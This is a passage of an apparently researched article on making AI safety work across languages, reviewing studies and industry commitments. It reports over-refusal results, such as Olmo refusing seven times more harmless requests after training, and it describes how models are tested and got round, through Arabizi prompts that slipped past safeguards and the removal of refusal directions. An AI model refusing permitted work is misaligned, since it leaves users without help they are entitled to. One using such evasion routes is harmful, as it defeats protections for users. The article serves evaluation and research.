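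However, English-only training also made the smaller model nearly 40 per cent less likely to answer questions in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian in the same language. A Czech user who receives an English refusal is protected, but may not understand why the model won't help. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language.

Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point on average, whichever dataset the researchers used. The larger model usually wrote more fluently after retraining, but made more mistakes, especially in the low-resource languages. The main results include no test of whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

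### Filling in templates

*How I Aligned Your Model* does measure over-refusal, and covers many more languages. Its templates can produce training data as well as the localised tests described earlier. Leaving blanks for the harmful words makes translation easier, because a well-behaved model will often refuse to translate the full request.

The blanks in the templates also make it easy to write harmless versions of harmful prompts. For example, the invented template "Where can I buy ___ without a prescription?" becomes a request the model should refuse when the blank is filled with the name of a restricted painkiller, but one it should answer when filled with "vitamin tablets". Training on both versions teaches the model to respond based on what the user wants rather than on sentence structure.

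The researchers turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million prompts in 44 languages. They set aside a fifth of the originals, and everything derived from them, for testing, and made a separate test in 60 languages. They first trained the models to imitate refusals and helpful answers, mixed with ordinary instructions, and then used preference training on pairs of the models' own answers. The table gives percentages before and after both training stages. The first two measures come from the 60-language test.

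| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers, and the improvement was almost as large in languages that were missing from the training data. This suggests that a developer needn't pay to collect data in every language in which it wants to protect users.

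As a side effect, Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before, while both Apertus models refused fewer. Llama barely changed on this test, but its refusal rate on a separate test of over-refusal rose from 4.6 to 24.8 per cent. All four models became worse at maths. The researchers suspect that the ordinary instructions in the training data may be partly responsible. If so, a company with better data could avoid much of the loss.

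People checked only a small part of the data. For 11 of the languages, safety experts who spoke them found the prompts natural, and agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones. So some of the refusals that the study counts as mistakes may have been sensible.

The main results compare each model with itself before training, not with a copy trained on the same amount of English data, so they can't show how much the extra languages contributed. Neither this study nor RefusEU reports its costs, though both used publicly funded supercomputers, in Switzerland and Poland. Once such a dataset exists, other developers can use it and pay only for the training run.

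Yong and colleagues suggest another way to make training data. Linguists and anthropologists would help write principles about what is harmful in a particular culture, and a model would criticise and revise its own answers according to those principles. Native speakers would then check the results. This might catch harms that don't appear in any English prompt, which templates can't catch because they start from English. Yong and colleagues propose this for future research and report no results.

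### Which languages lose the most usefulness

Safety training can make a model less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. For example, a cautious answer about medicines may leave out the dose. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether this loss of helpfulness is the same in every language.

They compared four open models with versions from which someone had removed the refusal direction. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which is a way of stopping a computer program. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" of a language is the score of the version without refusals:

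cost = P(the judge prefers the version without refusals)

A cost of 50 per cent means the two versions were equally helpful. The table averages three sets of questions. The last column covers Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Cost in English | Cost in five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% |
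| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages are "consistently" worse off. That is true of Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that does not take effect outside English. Their figures give this little support, since Qwen3 answered 7 per cent of harmful requests in English and between 3 and 10 per cent in the other five languages.

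"Cost" is also slightly misleading for Gemma and Qwen2.5. All their figures are below 50 per cent, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version, perhaps because removing refusals damages a model in other ways. The study found that the judge preferred the safety-trained version by a smaller margin outside English.

That difference seems to be real, since it shrank but remained when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On questions that don't sound dangerous, it fell from 19 points to 6 in Gemma and vanished in Qwen2.5, which suggests that it comes mainly from the models' caution rather than from general weakness in other languages. Refusals explain most of the loss on the most borderline questions. On other questions, the safety-trained models answered but gave less detail and fewer practical steps.

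The researchers also tested French and Ukrainian. Ukrainian had the widest gap from English averaged across the four models, though that average counts gains and losses alike. In Gemma, where the gap was a clear loss, Ukrainian's loss was 27 points larger than English's, the widest gap of any language.

Anyone who trains a model to refuse in more languages should therefore also measure what it can still do well in those languages. Refusal rates alone would make Olmo's training look like a complete success. Yoon and colleagues want developers to publish the safety cost for each language alongside its refusal rate. Developers are best placed to do this because outsiders can't remove the refusals from a closed model.

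### Testing by native speakers

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that native speakers try to break a model's safeguards, and that developers check every model judge separately in each language. It warns against testing only with fluent speakers who use one language at a time, because an attacker may mix languages, scripts, dialects and jargon.

Native speakers know which mixtures people use. For instance, many Arabic speakers write online messages in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. Yong and colleagues cite a study in which models behaved safely when prompts were in standard Arabic script but not when they were in Arabizi. Machine translation into Arabic would normally produce the standard script, so prompts translated this way would not reveal the problem.

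Local experts can also identify what a test should cover. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a health test translated from English might hardly mention it. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who explained which terms patients use and how long they like answers to be. The paper describes this as useful to developers, but doesn't report whether it made any model safer or more accurate.

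There is good evidence that native speakers catch errors. They corrected the model judge in the joint government test, and they doubted a third of the "harmless" labels in the template data. It's less clear how many extra failures they find for the money. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses models instead of human testers partly because recruiting native speakers is slow and expensive. A useful experiment would give two teams the same budget to test one model in, say, Hausa. One team would hire Hausa speakers to write prompts, and the other would translate thousands of English prompts and pay Hausa speakers only to check the answers. If the first team found serious failures that the second missed, the higher cost per prompt would be easier to justify.

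Bhatia and colleagues add that companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought. They want regular consultation, published results and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Like the advocates of independent institutes, they also want some of the testing done outside the companies' control.

### Dividing languages into tiers

Nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly. With 500 prompts in each and a minute to mark each answer, checking a single model would take about 58,000 hours. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers instead:

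1. **Full coverage** for a set of priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
2. **Basic coverage** for additional languages.
3. **A minimum safety floor** for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

To illustrate the possible savings, a hypothetical test of 200 languages could use 5,000 prompts each for ten languages, 500 each for 40 and 50 each for the other 150. Marking the 77,500 answers would take about 1,300 hours, which a large company could afford.

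The lowest tier would catch only gross failures. If a model fails on 5 per cent of harmful prompts, a test of 50 prompts has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails on 1 per cent, the chance drops to about 39 per cent. The Forum doesn't say how safe a model must be to pass this tier, or what a developer should do if the model falls short.

The criteria for the first tier can also conflict, since a language with many speakers may have few resources. Choosing languages partly by available resources would favour those that already have the best tests, but attackers will prefer languages with fewer resources and weaker tests. The Forum recognises this and says that tests of deliberate attacks should cover a wider range of languages than tests of ordinary use.

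It presents the tiers as something that "may be needed" and names no company that uses them. They are a sensible way to divide a limited budget, but no published results show whether testing by tier finds more problems than testing the twenty most widely spoken languages.

### Translation and teaching

Other proposals try to bring more people into the field. In 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) advertised for bilingual people to translate online material about effective altruism and related subjects. The Tlön project has translated such material, including work on the risks of AI, into Spanish and other languages. Local groups run introductory courses, which can attract far more applicants than they have places for, as the Cape Town fellowship mentioned earlier did.

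No published study seems to have measured whether these efforts produce more safety researchers or better safety research. Counts of translated pages, visitors or graduates don't measure this, because some of the people counted would have managed in English and others never joined the field. Todd's warning about hasty translation is also untested.

Courses would be easier to evaluate than websites. Suppose 200 qualified people in Latin America apply for 100 places on a course taught in Spanish. The organisers could choose by lottery, then ask all 200 two years later whether they had worked on AI safety and what they had produced. If 15 of those who took the course had worked on AI safety, against 5 of those who hadn't taken it, the course would have brought about ten people into the field, and a funder could calculate the cost per person. To learn whether the language mattered, the organisers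 could offer half of the places in English to applicants who speak both languages.

Machine translation has weakened the case for paying people to translate in bulk. Funders would probably do better to pay them to settle terminology, check important texts and write new material for local readers.

### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies have also made public promises. At a summit in India in February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

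The first commitment is to study how AI affects jobs and the economy. Under the second, organisations and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts", according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. According to an agency report in the Lokmat Times, the effort will preserve "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

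Bhatia and colleagues call this commitment a massive step forward and describe it as a nonbinding requirement for developers to test their models in several languages. The reported wording seems weaker than that. A company could help to build a Tamil benchmark, never test its own model on it, and still claim to have met the commitment. The wording also sets no number of languages, deadline or minimum score, and doesn't mention publishing results. Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitment could become a "mere box-checking exercise".

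A commitment can require every signatory to publish a result for each language it supports while leaving the choice of method open. That flexibility is reasonable because methods are changing quickly, and a rule that fixed today's benchmarks might soon force companies to run obsolete tests.

The Frontier Model Forum's July brief on languages cites the commitments, which five of the Forum's six member firms signed. This suggests that the companies are at least discussing the subject. Better evidence that they are keeping the commitments would be new public benchmarks in languages that had none, and system cards that report safety separately for each language. Anyone could check the system cards by comparing those a company published before February 2026 with its later ones.

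### The Gates Foundation's coalition

In September 2026, 60 organisations made a larger promise, announced in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA and the OpenAI Foundation. Senegal's digital ministry, Britain's Foreign Office, Unicef and the World Bank also signed, as did African groups such as Masakhane, Lelapa AI and Sunbird. Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

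The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in today's models "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". The signatories plan to build open language data, track progress with benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and reach people "safely".

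This promise is more specific than the New Delhi one because it includes a date and a number of people. But it doesn't define "able to use", so the definition will have to come from the benchmarks. A voice assistant might count if it understands simple questions in Hausa, or only if it can reliably discuss a difficult pregnancy.

The meaning of "safely" matters more for AI safety. The statement explains it as protecting privacy, consent and communities' control over their data. These protections are important, especially to people who object to companies taking text from the web without permission, but the statement doesn't mention refusing harmful requests or testing safeguards. A company could therefore help to meet the goal with a model that is fluent in Hausa but helps users commit fraud in that language.

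The programme could increase some dangers at first if developers improve comprehension before they extend safety training. One solution is to test safeguards whenever developers improve support for a language, using the same new data.

Improving a model's language skills also prevents harm directly. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) gives an example from a foundation report in which a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken and a model translates this as having "thrown away water". Refusal training would not help her. For people who depend on such a service, the most important safeguard is a model that understands their language.

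Pollard also reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and that the foundation may press its partners to fill gaps. The members plan to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. The week before, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but the reports contain no figure for how much of that will go to languages. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told the Associated Press that the language work should go ahead even if developers stopped improving their models, because existing tools would be useful in more languages.

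### Which proposals have results behind them

Safety training in more languages has the strongest experimental support, since two projects sharply reduced harmful answers this way. Neither has shown that the reduction came from the variety of languages rather than the amount of data, and some models became meaningfully less useful. There is good evidence that testing by native speakers catches mistakes, but little on what each discovery costs. Reporting results by language is worth doing because it takes little effort and can reveal failures that an average hides.

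Coverage tiers, translation programmes and the two public commitments have prominent supporters, but no one has published a measure of their effect on safety. The Gates coalition is well placed to produce one because it can't support every language at once. It could test the safeguards of its members' models in 100 languages at the start, pair similar languages, choose by lot which of each pair to support first, and compare the two a year later. The results would show whether new data had made models safer as well as more fluent, in time to change the programme for later languages.
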